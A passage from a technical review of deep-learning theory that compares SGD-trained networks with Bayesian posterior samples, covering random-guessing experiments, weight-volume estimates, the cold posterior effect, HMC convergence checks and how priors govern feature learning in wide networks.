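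An approximation that matches the prior well may still get the posterior wrong, because the posterior comes from the tiny part of the prior that fits the data. Suppose the approximation misjudges the fit of one group of networks by 1% per training example and is exact for another group. After 10,000 examples, the relative probability of the two groups would be wrong by a factor of about 10⁴³. Nobody has shown that errors of this kind occur here, but checks on typical random networks would not reveal them. Under standard scaling, hidden layers also don't learn at infinite width, though they can in finite networks. The cross-entropy experiments also use expectation propagation, which adds error, and their points lie further from exact agreement.

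Mingard and colleagues found by direct measurement that wide networks trained with SGD find much the same functions as a Gaussian process. The claim that the finite network's posterior would find them too is an inference. Checking it requires sampling finite networks, which is possible only for very small training sets.

### Finding networks by guessing

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) sampled finite networks with Guess and Check, the procedure from Buzaglo and colleagues' proof that draws random weights repeatedly until the network fits the training data. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and the tasks were pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 2 to 32 training examples. Much larger tests would take too many guesses. Random guessing between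 two equally likely classes would label all 32 examples correctly about once in 4 billion attempts, and with ten equally likely classes it would do so once in 10³² attempts.

Guessing reportedly reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. LeNet can fit the training set while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, so an inability to overfit does not explain the result.

However, the comparison depended on sorting the networks by loss. Doubling the weights of one layer in a ReLU network doubles the outputs, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged but lowers the cross-entropy loss if those labels are all correct. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided the outputs by the product of the sizes of the layers' weights before computing the loss. They compared SGD with guessing among networks whose normalised losses fell in the same range. In slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all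 you need*, Chiang acknowledges that SGD would do "much much better" without this sorting, because guessing mostly finds networks with higher losses.

Sorting by loss tests whether networks with the same normalised loss generalise equally well, no matter how one finds them. The strong claim also requires SGD and random sampling to reach each level of loss about equally often, and they did not.

For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues instead used pattern search, which changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search, which tries random changes to the best network so far. The networks found by both methods generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. This is good evidence that networks do not need gradient-based training to generalise, but it is not direct evidence about volume, a limitation noted in the slides. Both methods also follow a path from a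 starting point, so they may share some of SGD's biases.

### Why a similar experiment gave a different answer

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced much of the agreement to SGD's starting weights. They collected 2,000 LeNet networks from SGD and 2,000 from guessing, all of which fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights were uniform between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners use, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guessing's accuracy hardly changed.

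Large starting weights produce large outputs. Once the network classifies the training examples correctly, the loss is then almost zero, and the gradient is so small that SGD barely changes the weights. When an output is 20 units on the correct side of the decision boundary, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. At 0.2 units it is 0.45, so training continues to push the output away from the boundary.

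Rescaling a layer does not change any labels, so it does not affect guessing. All the uniform starting distributions that Peleg and Hein tried therefore give the same prior and posterior over functions. But SGD found much better functions from some of them than from others, so on this task the posterior over functions cannot predict what training finds. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guessing had found, which already fitted the data. SGD improved almost all of them, and the results looked like those of ordinary training.

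Part of the gap may come from the choice of posterior. Guess and Check accepts any network that gets every training label right, whether the margin is narrow or wide. SGD on cross-entropy keeps widening the margins after the network fits every label, and a cold posterior based on cross-entropy would also favour wide margins. Neither team sampled from such a posterior. But margins are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because SGD networks were still more accurate than random networks at the same loss when Peleg and Hein stopped training after one epoch. At that point, the two groups had similar normalised losses.

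The two teams also disagreed about whether guessing improves as networks get wider. Chiang and colleagues had found that it does. Peleg and Hein found that this improvement appears only among networks with the same normalised loss, and that it depends on how the loss is normalised. The earlier method measured the size of a weight matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. By that measure, the identity matrix has size 10 for 100 units and size 2 for 4 units, although neither stretches its input. The same normalised loss can therefore mean different things in wide and narrow networks. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope they found in the network's output on the training and test images, guessing got worse as networks got wider.

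Peleg and Hein based their conclusions on average accuracy over all the fitting networks, which needs no normalisation. In a fully connected network, LeNet and a small ResNet, greater width clearly improved SGD's accuracy but barely changed that of guessing. Wider random networks were also no more likely to fit the training data. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Greater depth made guessing worse in every case and made SGD either worse or no better, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. They do not conclude that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets had at most 32 examples.

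### Tests with more data

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They adapted methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. On four tasks, including digit recognition and house prices, typical networks with low training loss did as well as or better than those trained with SGD. This advantage shrank as networks became wider, which fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps SGD in particular.

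In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) proposed that the amount of data explains the conflict, and tested training set sizes between the extremes. Their networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and learned all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST from 30, 300 or 600 examples. Weights drawn at random would almost never fit the training data, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm. It walks randomly through weight space and adds a penalty to each combination of training and test accuracy every time it visits it, which makes a return less likely. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties give the logarithm of the number of weight settings with each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

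For the smallest of their three networks, the test accuracies were:

| Data set | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

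The gap between training and random sampling shrank in all twelve comparisons (three networks, two data sets and two training methods) when the number of examples rose from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600 examples, it shrank in eight comparisons and grew in four. At 600 examples, training was still ahead by 5 to 14 percentage points.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's bias matters most when data are scarce and that weight volume matters more as data accumulate. In percentage points, the accuracy gap between gradient descent and random sampling does shrink with more data, but partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the advantage of training grew by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The amount of data also probably doesn't fully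 explain the conflict, because Yang and colleagues used only 250 training images in their digit task. Yang and colleagues also used continuous weights and selected networks by low loss instead of zero errors, and either choice could matter.

Recent theory helps explain why randomly sampled networks should make fewer errors with more data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the narrow-teacher theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. If a network of width w and depth d explains the data, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error rate of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, much smaller than the large network's roughly 9 million weights.

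Their theorem also covers wrong labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound becomes roughly Wε given enough data. At a width of 1,000, the bound is uninformative unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong, so it is not useful at the noise levels where Mingard and colleagues saw training and the posterior diverge. The theorem describes only random sampling, so SGD could still find different functions that generalise better or worse.

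### The probability of drawing a trained network

For larger networks, nobody can count how often random sampling produces a given function. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead measured the region around one trained network. They moved away from the trained weights in a random direction until the network's predictions had changed by an average Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.01. Repeating this in many directions gives the approximate shape of the region, and integrating the starting distribution over it gives the probability that a random draw lands there. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate was 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

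The estimate is probably too low. In high dimensions, a few very flat directions contribute most of the volume, and random sampling almost never picks them. Scherlis and Belrose show that the simple version of the method typically underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved it by sampling flat directions more often, using information that the Adam optimiser already records, but they do not know how close the result is to the true volume. The Pythia figure is about 12 decimal digits for each of the model's 31 million weights, whereas a standard 32-bit number holds about 7. Either the estimate is still far too low, or many trained weights lie far outside the range of typical starting values.

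The method also covers only points that a straight line can reach from the trained weights without leaving the region. It misses all other regions of weight space that give a similar function, including the copies made by reordering hidden units. A single layer of 1,024 units has about 10²⁶⁴⁰ orderings. These copies matter little when comparing two networks with the same architecture, because both have them. But one function may also have many more unrelated regions than another. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) similarly argues that the minima training finds need not be the largest, since many small ones can add up to a large volume.

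Scherlis and Belrose used the method to compare a normal image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to do well on its training data and badly on a set of other images. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, as the volume account predicts. But it had the larger volume until around 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images began to deteriorate.

This shows that a badly generalising network can occupy less volume, but not that training finds networks in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample from the posterior. They favour a weaker version, in which training ends up in each separate low-loss region with probability proportional to the region's prior probability, but need not sample correctly within it. In a small experiment by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, SGD reached one cluster of solutions more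 often than its posterior probability would imply, which suggests that even the weaker version holds only approximately. As a more direct test, Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the volume of starting weights that lead to a given trained behaviour.

### The reach of these comparisons

Counting functions works only with small test sets. If a function has a probability of one in a thousand on 100 images, a comparable function on 200 images has a probability of about one in a million, so doubling the test set roughly squares the number of training runs needed. Mingard and colleagues used at most 100 test examples and two classes. Pakman and colleagues used ten classes and 10,000 test images, but compared only overall accuracy, which can be the same for different functions. Neither kind of test covers a language model, for which even one training run is expensive.

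The results also depend on the distribution of the starting weights, which affects the two methods differently. Peleg and Hein showed that rescaling a layer can greatly change which functions SGD finds without changing the posterior over functions. Other changes to the prior alter the posterior too, and Valle Pérez and colleagues had already found that SGD and the posterior agreed much less under a narrower prior. A reported match between SGD and the posterior therefore applies to a particular pair of starting distribution and prior.

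Finally, all these experiments compare only outputs. Two networks can give the same labels to every test image and still compute them in different ways. The Gaussian process in Mingard and colleagues' experiments is an extreme case. Its hidden layers learn nothing from the labels, yet it reproduced most of the functions found by networks whose hidden layers could learn.

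## Whether posterior samples predict as well as trained networks

The comparisons so far relied on very small training sets or on the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network. Researchers have to sample finite networks to find out how well the posterior predicts on ordinary image and text tasks. Samplers can only run for a limited time, so a low test score can mean either that the posterior predicts badly or that the sampler never reached it.

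### How the samplers work

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding without friction over a landscape of height U(w) = L(w) − log π(w). Each iteration starts by drawing a random momentum m, with one standard Gaussian number per weight. The sampler then follows the particle by repeating three updates with step size Δ:

m ← m − (Δ/2)∇U(w), w ← w + Δm, m ← m − (Δ/2)∇U(w).

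Exact motion would keep the total energy H = U(w) + ½|m|² constant. The finite steps introduce errors, so at the end the sampler accepts the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_before − H_after)) and otherwise keeps the old ones. With this correction, the sampler's long-run distribution is exactly the posterior.

If the posterior were a Gaussian with standard deviation α in every direction, the particle would oscillate with period 2πα. After a quarter of a period, its position would be α times its starting momentum, which is an independent sample. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) therefore followed the particle for a time πα/2, using the prior's standard deviation as α. On CIFAR-10, with a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, that took 70,248 steps per sample, each requiring a pass through all the training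 data. With steps ten times as large, the acceptance rate fell from 72% to 22%. One sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips, and the whole run took as much compute as 60 million epochs of SGD.

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics is much cheaper because it estimates the gradient from a small batch and skips the accept-or-reject step. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a version with momentum:

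m ← (1 − hγ)m − h∇U(w) + √(2hγT) ξ, then w ← w + hm.

Here h is the step size, γ is a friction coefficient and ξ is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step. At T = 0 the update is SGD with momentum. Batch noise and finite steps both distort the samples. To reduce the distortion, Wenzel and colleagues rescaled the updates layer by layer and repeatedly lowered the step size towards zero, keeping one sample at the end of each cycle. A run of 1,500 epochs gave them 27 samples.

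They also checked two averages whose correct values are known from theory. The squared momentum of a weight should average T, and so should the weight multiplied by the slope of U with respect to that weight. For their image classifier, 98.9% of the momentum readings fell inside a 99% confidence interval, compared with 67.6% without the two refinements.

The usual check on whether a sampler has run long enough is R-hat, which compares several chains, or independent runs from different starting weights. It applies to one quantity at a time, such as the probability that the network assigns to "cat" for a particular image. For M long chains,

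R-hat ≈ 1 + (1 + 1/M) × (variance of the chain means) / (average variance within a chain).

Suppose the probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each of two chains. If the chain means are 0.49 and 0.51, R-hat is 1.03. If they are 0.4 and 0.6, R-hat is 4, and the chains are clearly sampling different distributions.

### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues drew posterior samples of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, using CIFAR-10. They also sampled a network with convolutional and recurrent layers that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. At T = 1, the averaged prediction of the ResNet-20 samples was correct for 88.2% of test images, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained with SGD. The posterior samples did worse even though averaging should have given them an advantage.

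Performance improved markedly below T = 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the averaged prediction beat both the standard posterior and the SGD network. On film reviews, accuracy at T = 1 was about 82%, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues call this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. They divide both the loss and the log prior by T, so at T = 0.01 each training example counts 100 times and a Gaussian prior has a hundredth of its original variance.

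If the effect holds generally, samples from the standard posterior are poor substitutes for trained networks, and researchers should study a much colder posterior instead.

Wenzel and colleagues first checked their sampler for faults. They drew small networks from the prior and used them to label artificial data, for which T = 1 must give the best predictions on average. Their sampler agreed closely with HMC on this data, and both did best at T = 1. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 1 were best for every batch size from 32 to 256. They estimated by extrapolation that even infinitely many samples would have reduced the test loss at T = 1 only from 0.358 to 0.341, which was still worse than at lower temperatures.

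The film-review result is less certain. Izmailov and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with the 81% they read from the original paper.

### Data augmentation

On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation. The original experiment's code randomly flipped and shifted each image every time it passed the image to the network. They repeated the experiment with and without this step, using either batch normalisation or filter response normalisation. Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, which complicates the likelihood, while filter response normalisation treats each image separately.

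| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling raised accuracy by about 4 points with augmentation and lowered it without augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test with neither augmentation nor batch normalisation. Their best cold posterior reached 87.8% accuracy, against 87.1% at T = 1, and the test losses were equal. The large effect disappears in both sets of results, but the two teams disagree about whether a small one remains.

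A likely reason is that augmentation adds information that the likelihood does not count. Flips and shifts of up to four pixels in each direction turn one image into 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 versions, but the formula treats them as a single observation. The right temperature would be 1/162 if every version were as informative as a new image, and 1 if the extra versions added nothing. Izmailov and colleagues consider some cooling reasonable for this reason. Wenzel and colleagues had argued instead that the number of examples in the formula should stay the same, because the augmented objective already corresponds to a Bayesian posterior with a different prior.

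### Curated labels

Laurence Aitchison proposed that the labels in benchmark datasets are cleaner than the likelihood implies. Suppose the makers of a dataset keep an image only if k people independently give it the same label. If each person has probability p of choosing that label according to the network, the probability that all k choose it is p^k. The log-likelihood is then k times the usual value, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1/k for the loss.

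Accounting for curation also answers an objection to treating a cold likelihood as an ordinary one. Raising the class probabilities to the power 1/T makes them add up to less than one. Wenzel and colleagues showed that an extra outcome could take the remaining probability, but rejected this as un-Bayesian because the outcome can never occur. In a curated dataset, the extra outcome naturally represents the case where the labellers disagreed and the image was left out.

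According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation accounts for only some of the effect even in Aitchison's own results. Curation also does not explain why turning off augmentation made such a difference on CIFAR-10, since the labels stayed the same.

### Misspecification and underfitting

Both explanations involve a misspecified likelihood, one that does not describe how the data arose. But misspecification can also make a posterior too confident, and cooling would then increase that overconfidence. In a chapter of *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), Yijie Zhang, Yi-Shan Wu, Luis Ortega and Andres Masegosa prove that misspecification produces the cold posterior effect only if the standard posterior underfits.

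The role of underfitting follows from how the training loss depends on temperature. For the tempered posterior π exp(−L/T), differentiating the average loss of the samples gives

d⟨L⟩/dT = Var(L)/T².

The right-hand side is never negative, so cooling never worsens the samples' fit to the training data. It improves predictions on new data only if the samples were underfitting. Augmentation and curation both cause underfitting because the formula gives the data too little weight.

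### Poor priors

A prior can cause underfitting too. Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 networks from their standard Gaussian prior and found that a typical draw put nearly all CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which is an odd prior belief about a dataset with ten equally common classes. However, cold posteriors remained better at every prior variance they tried, and when they scaled each layer's variance as practitioners scale initial weights. In fully connected networks, the best temperature fell as the networks became deeper or wider.

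Izmailov and colleagues found that the prior mattered much less. On film reviews, a Gaussian prior gave 86.6% accuracy, a mixture of two Gaussians 86.3%, and a logistic prior, which allows more large weights, 86.9%. Posterior averages also beat SGD at every prior variance they tried, on both film reviews and CIFAR-10. They did not use data augmentation, which may be why the two teams reached such different conclusions.

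Experiments with priors fitted to data are inconclusive. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* reports earlier work in which such priors weakened the cold posterior effect in small models and strengthened it in larger ones. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three factors alone, so it has more than one possible cause. Augmentation explains most of the effect in ResNet-20, but the cause may be different in other experiments.

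### HMC on real images

For their main comparison, Izmailov and colleagues ran three HMC chains at T = 1 on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without augmentation. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and averaged the predictions of the remaining 720. They also measured agreement, the share of test images for which a method's top predicted class matched HMC's. For HMC, they measured agreement between one chain and the other two.

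| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC average | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin average | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |

HMC's 6-point lead over a single SGD network comes mostly from averaging, since its lead over an ensemble of 50 SGD networks is 1.1 points. An ensemble of trained networks is also a fairly good substitute for the posterior average. Its predictions match HMC's on 91.5% of images, while two sets of HMC samples match each other on 94%.

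Individual HMC samples were worse than SGD networks. A rough explanation is that posterior samples have an average loss about λT/n above the minimum, where λ is the local learning coefficient. If λ were 10,000, samples at T = 1 with 40,960 images would be about 0.24 above the minimum, and samples at T = 0.001 would be almost at it. SGD keeps reducing the loss and ends much lower than a typical sample at T = 1. Consistent with this, Wenzel and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with SGD, switched to posterior sampling for 500 epochs, then switched back to SGD. The network recovered its original accuracy, so SGD could undo the increase in loss that sampling had caused.

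The comparison also leaves out data augmentation, which practitioners use routinely. The SGD network in the table scored 83.4%, while the one Wenzel and colleagues trained with augmentation on all 50,000 images scored 92.2%, higher than the HMC average. These networks differed in other ways too. Still, the HMC result shows that posterior averages can match ensembles under equal conditions, but it doesn't show that they beat the best ordinary training.

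### Corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues also tested the same networks on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. On these images, the HMC average no longer beat a single SGD network and fell 6 points behind the ensemble. The Langevin sampler, which takes less computation than HMC but approximates the posterior less exactly, did best of the four.

The problem also appeared in a small network on handwritten digits. Under heavy noise, SGD had about 60% accuracy and a single HMC sample had about 20%. At a low temperature (T = 0.001), the same HMC method did about as well as SGD, which suggests that the fault lies in the standard posterior and not in the sampler.

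Izmailov (2023), in *Deconstructing Models and Methods in Deep Learning*, uses dead pixels, which are zero in every training image, to motivate an explanation of how noise disturbs posterior samples. The weights on these pixels keep their prior distribution, like the weight c in the first section's two-input network. When noise makes the pixels non-zero, the random weights pass it on. With 100 dead pixels, weights of standard deviation 0.2 and noise of standard deviation 3, each first-layer unit receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 6. Weight decay in ordinary training shrinks these weights towards zero, which removes the disturbance. The same applies to any combination of pixels that never varies in training. As a remedy, Izmailov proposes a prior based on the covariance of the training inputs.

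### Whether the chains reached the posterior

R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews. It was also below 1.1 for most individual weights, but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space.

Lucius Bushnaq accepts the strong claim about weight volume, and infers from it that SGD should do no better than Bayesian updating. In the post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Bushnaq therefore argues that the chains did not sample the posterior. Bushnaq thinks they probably jumped quickly from basin to basin and spent too little time in the large basins, which contain the simple solutions that generalise well.

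When predictions are averaged, the HMC networks generalise worse than SGD only on corrupted images, although the post describes them as generalising worse without this qualification. The objection still deserves an answer because the weights mixed poorly.

Some of the poor mixing is harmless. No chain can visit all the orderings of a layer's hidden units, but under the usual priors every ordering has the same posterior probability and gives the same function. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2024), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, point out that in the exact posterior, the incoming weights of all units in a layer have identical distributions. HMC estimates of these distributions differ between units, so they do not cover the full posterior over weights. But a chain that samples one ordering correctly still gives the right predictions.

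The two-weight network with ab = 0.5 shows how misleading R-hat can be for weights. If one chain samples only positive values of both weights and another only negative values, R-hat for a is about 77, even though every sample in both chains computes 0.5x.

The mechanism Bushnaq proposes is also unlikely. In HMC, the long-run flow of probability from one basin to another equals the flow back, so a chain that moves freely between basins spends time in each in proportion to its posterior probability, however fast it jumps. Errors arise when chains move too rarely, and Izmailov and colleagues think a single chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated basins. If basins with different functions have the wrong shares of the samples, too few jumps are the more probable reason. Similar predictions from three chains make such an error less likely but cannot rule it out.

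Bushnaq's premise that nothing can beat Bayesian updating also needs a qualification, because Bayesian prediction is optimal on average over tasks drawn from the assumed prior, not on every task. Suppose we estimate a number w from one measurement with noise of variance 1, using a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The Bayesian estimate is half the measurement. Its expected squared error is (w² + 1)/4, which averages 0.5 over the prior, whereas using the measurement itself as the estimate gives an error of 1 for every w. But if w is 3, the Bayesian estimate's error is 2.5. The CIFAR-10 labels did not come from a network with random Gaussian weights, and corrupted test images also violate the assumption that test and training data come from the same source. If posterior samples predict worse than SGD-trained networks in such cases, that alone is not evidence that the sampling failed.

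### Larger sampling budgets

Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, drew far more samples from smaller networks, up to 10 million from 10,000 chains. They wanted to know how the posterior changes when a network has more hidden units than it needs.

In small networks, the distributions of individual weights had separate peaks, and each chain tended to stay near one of them. In larger networks the gaps between peaks filled in, and many weights had distributions close to the prior. A linear network with M hidden units shows why. If the sum of M products of two weights has to equal a slope β, the covariance between the two weights in each pair is only β/M. For β = 1 and M = 100 it is 0.01, so the distribution of any one pair is almost the same as the prior, although the 100 products together fix the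 slope. Kobialka and colleagues found complicated correlations between weights in larger networks too, which shows that the data can affect the weights jointly even when their individual distributions are close to the prior.

They also proved a rule about the sizes of the layers. Let layer l have d_l weights with prior variance τ². In a ReLU network without bias terms, opposite rescalings of adjacent layers cancel, so the weights of each layer multiplied by their loss gradients have the same sum. At T = 1, the average of a weight times the slope of U is 1, the identity that Wenzel and colleagues used to check their sampler. Together these give

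E|W_l|² − d_l τ² = the same value for every layer.

Without data, the expected squared size of a layer would be d_l τ², so the data shift every layer's expected squared size by the same amount. Gradient flow instead conserves the imbalance between layers in the starting weights. Biases break the symmetry, and in the experiments the first and last layers looked less like the prior than the middle ones.

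Adding chains stopped improving predictions after about 10 to 20, both for a fully connected network that predicted the noise of aerofoils and for a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. This is encouraging, and it supports the finding of Izmailov and colleagues that a few chains capture most of the variety in predictions. But the plateau shows only that more chains of the same kind add little. It would look the same if all the chains missed the same region of the posterior.

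### A test that starts from a known sample

In *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023) describe a stricter test of whether a chain has reached equilibrium. They draw the weights of a teacher network from the prior and use the network to label the training data, adding the noise that the likelihood assumes. The teacher's weights are then an exact posterior sample, because drawing a teacher and then the data gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data and then a network from the posterior. They start one chain at the teacher's weights and another in the ordinary way. If the second chain has reached equilibrium, its test error should settle at the same level as the first chain's.

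They tried this on a network with 50 inputs and 10 hidden units, using a sampler that redraws one group of variables at a time. A chain that started with all weights at zero passed after about 100,000 steps, whereas R-hat had suggested that it converged after 60,000. Two chains that started from random weights never passed. Both got stuck at the same test error, which was higher than that of the chain that started from the teacher. R-hat between them was close to 1, which wrongly indicated that they had converged.

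HMC can also get stuck. In a comparison over 72 artificial datasets, it was the fastest method when it reached equilibrium, taking about 130 seconds on average against 3,200 for the other sampler. But it reached equilibrium about 20% less often. So a low R-hat on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, even for predictions.

The teacher test works only with artificial labels, so it cannot directly validate the chains run on the real CIFAR-10 labels. Researchers could draw a ResNet-20 from the prior, use it to label the CIFAR-10 images, and run the same sampler on those labels. But the prior draws that Wenzel and colleagues examined put nearly all images into a few classes, and a chain might pass the test on such an easy task and still get stuck on the real one.

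## How the prior decides whether hidden layers learn anything

Most experiments in the previous section used independent Gaussian weights as the prior, but the variance of those Gaussians still has to be chosen. The choice affects the accuracy of the predictions, and in a wide network the size of the output weights under the prior also determines whether the hidden layers respond to the labels at all. Two researchers can therefore sample the posterior of the same architecture on the same data and disagree about whether the hidden layers learned any features, because their priors give the output weights different variances.

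Take a network with one hidden layer of N units,

f(x) = c Σ_i a_i φ(w_i · x),

where w_i holds the weights into unit i, φ is the nonlinear function, and each output weight a_i is a standard Gaussian under the prior. Standard scaling sets c = 1/√N, which keeps the outputs of a random network at about the same size however wide it is. Mean-field scaling sets c = 1/N, so the outputs of a random network shrink as it gets wider. Some authors put the factor c into the prior instead, as an output-weight variance of 1/N or 1/N², which gives the same distribution over functions.

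### The Gaussian-process limit

Under standard scaling, a random network's output is a sum of N independent terms that average to zero. For two inputs x and x′, terms from different units cancel on average, which leaves

E[f(x)f(x′)] = (1/N) Σ_i E[φ(w_i · x)φ(w_i · x′)] = K(x, x′).

Every unit contributes the same average, so N drops out. K is the kernel, a table of similarities between inputs. By the central limit theorem, the outputs become jointly Gaussian as N grows, which gives the Gaussian process that earlier sections compared with SGD. The same argument applies layer by layer in deeper networks.

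With n training labels y and label noise of variance σ², the averaged prediction for a new input x is

k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs. For example, suppose there is one training input with label 1 and K = 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the new input has similarity 0.6 to the training input. The prediction is 0.6/1.25 = 0.48. The label matters only in this last step. The similarity of 0.6 comes from the inputs, the nonlinearity and the prior.

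It is less obvious why the labels leave the hidden layer alone, since the posterior covers the hidden weights too. For a particular network, let

K̂(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ_i φ(w_i · x)φ(w_i · x′)

be the kernel of its actual hidden layer. Once the hidden weights are fixed, the outputs are Gaussian with covariance K̂. The posterior probability of K̂ is therefore proportional to

exp(−NΓ(K̂)) × exp(−½ yᵀ(K̂ + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K̂ + σ²I)).

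The first factor is the prior probability of K̂. The function Γ is zero when K̂ equals K and positive otherwise. It is multiplied by N because K̂ is an average over N independent units, so it can differ much from K only if many units deviate together. The second factor is the likelihood of the labels, and its exponent grows with the number of examples n, not with the width N. If n stays fixed while N grows, the prior factor dominates and K̂ stays at K. Helias and colleagues describe the inner part of such a network as "stiff" and conclude that only the output weights learn.

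A small example shows how little the hidden layer changes. It uses a linear network, φ(h) = h, and two training inputs whose prior kernel is the identity matrix. Their labels are +1 and −1, with negligible noise. At large width N, the posterior average similarity between the two hidden representations is about −1/N, or −0.001 with 1,000 units. The network still fits both labels exactly because each unit's contribution needs to shift by only about 1/√N. Multiplying each of these N shifts by 1/√N and adding them changes the output by an amount of order 1.

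### Small changes at finite width

Real networks have finite width, so their hidden layers do learn something. In 2021, Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues, in *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks*, calculated the largest correction to the infinite-width kernel. For deep linear networks with hidden layers of equal width and weights of suitably scaled unit variance, the average kernel of hidden layer ℓ at low temperature is approximately

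X + (ℓD/N)(Y − X).

Here X is the table of similarities between the inputs, Y is the same table for the labels, and D is the number of outputs. The kernel moves a fraction ℓD/N of the way from the input similarities towards the label similarities. In the two-input example, Y has −1 off the diagonal and X has 0, which gives the −1/N above. At high temperature, the labels' effect on the kernel is much smaller and falls as 1/T².

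If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/width over the layers up to and including ℓ replaces ℓ/N. A narrow layer therefore increases learning in every layer after it. In a network with one output and hidden layers of 1,000, 20 and 1,000 units, the fractions are 0.001, 0.051 and 0.052, so the last hidden layer changes about 50 times as much as the first, although the two are equally wide.

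Zavatone-Veth and colleagues checked the formula by Langevin sampling. In a linear network with two hidden layers, given 5,000 handwritten digits, the change in the kernel fell as 1/N and was twice as large in the second layer as in the first. They could not evaluate the formula for deep nonlinear networks because the correlations it requires between kernels have no closed form. However, a ReLU network with three hidden layers behaved as the linear case suggests. When they widened the layers around a narrow one, the change before the narrow layer fell roughly as 1/N, while the changes in the narrow layer and the one after it stayed almost constant. Their general result for other architectures is a conjecture, and they give no bound on the terms it neglects.

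A change of 1/N per entry can matter because the entries change in a coordinated way. With n labels of +1 or −1, the table Y has the value n along the pattern of the labels, where all its n² entries reinforce one another. The labels therefore add about n/N to the first hidden layer's kernel along that pattern, which is no longer a small correction when there are as many examples as hidden units.

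### When the data grow with the width

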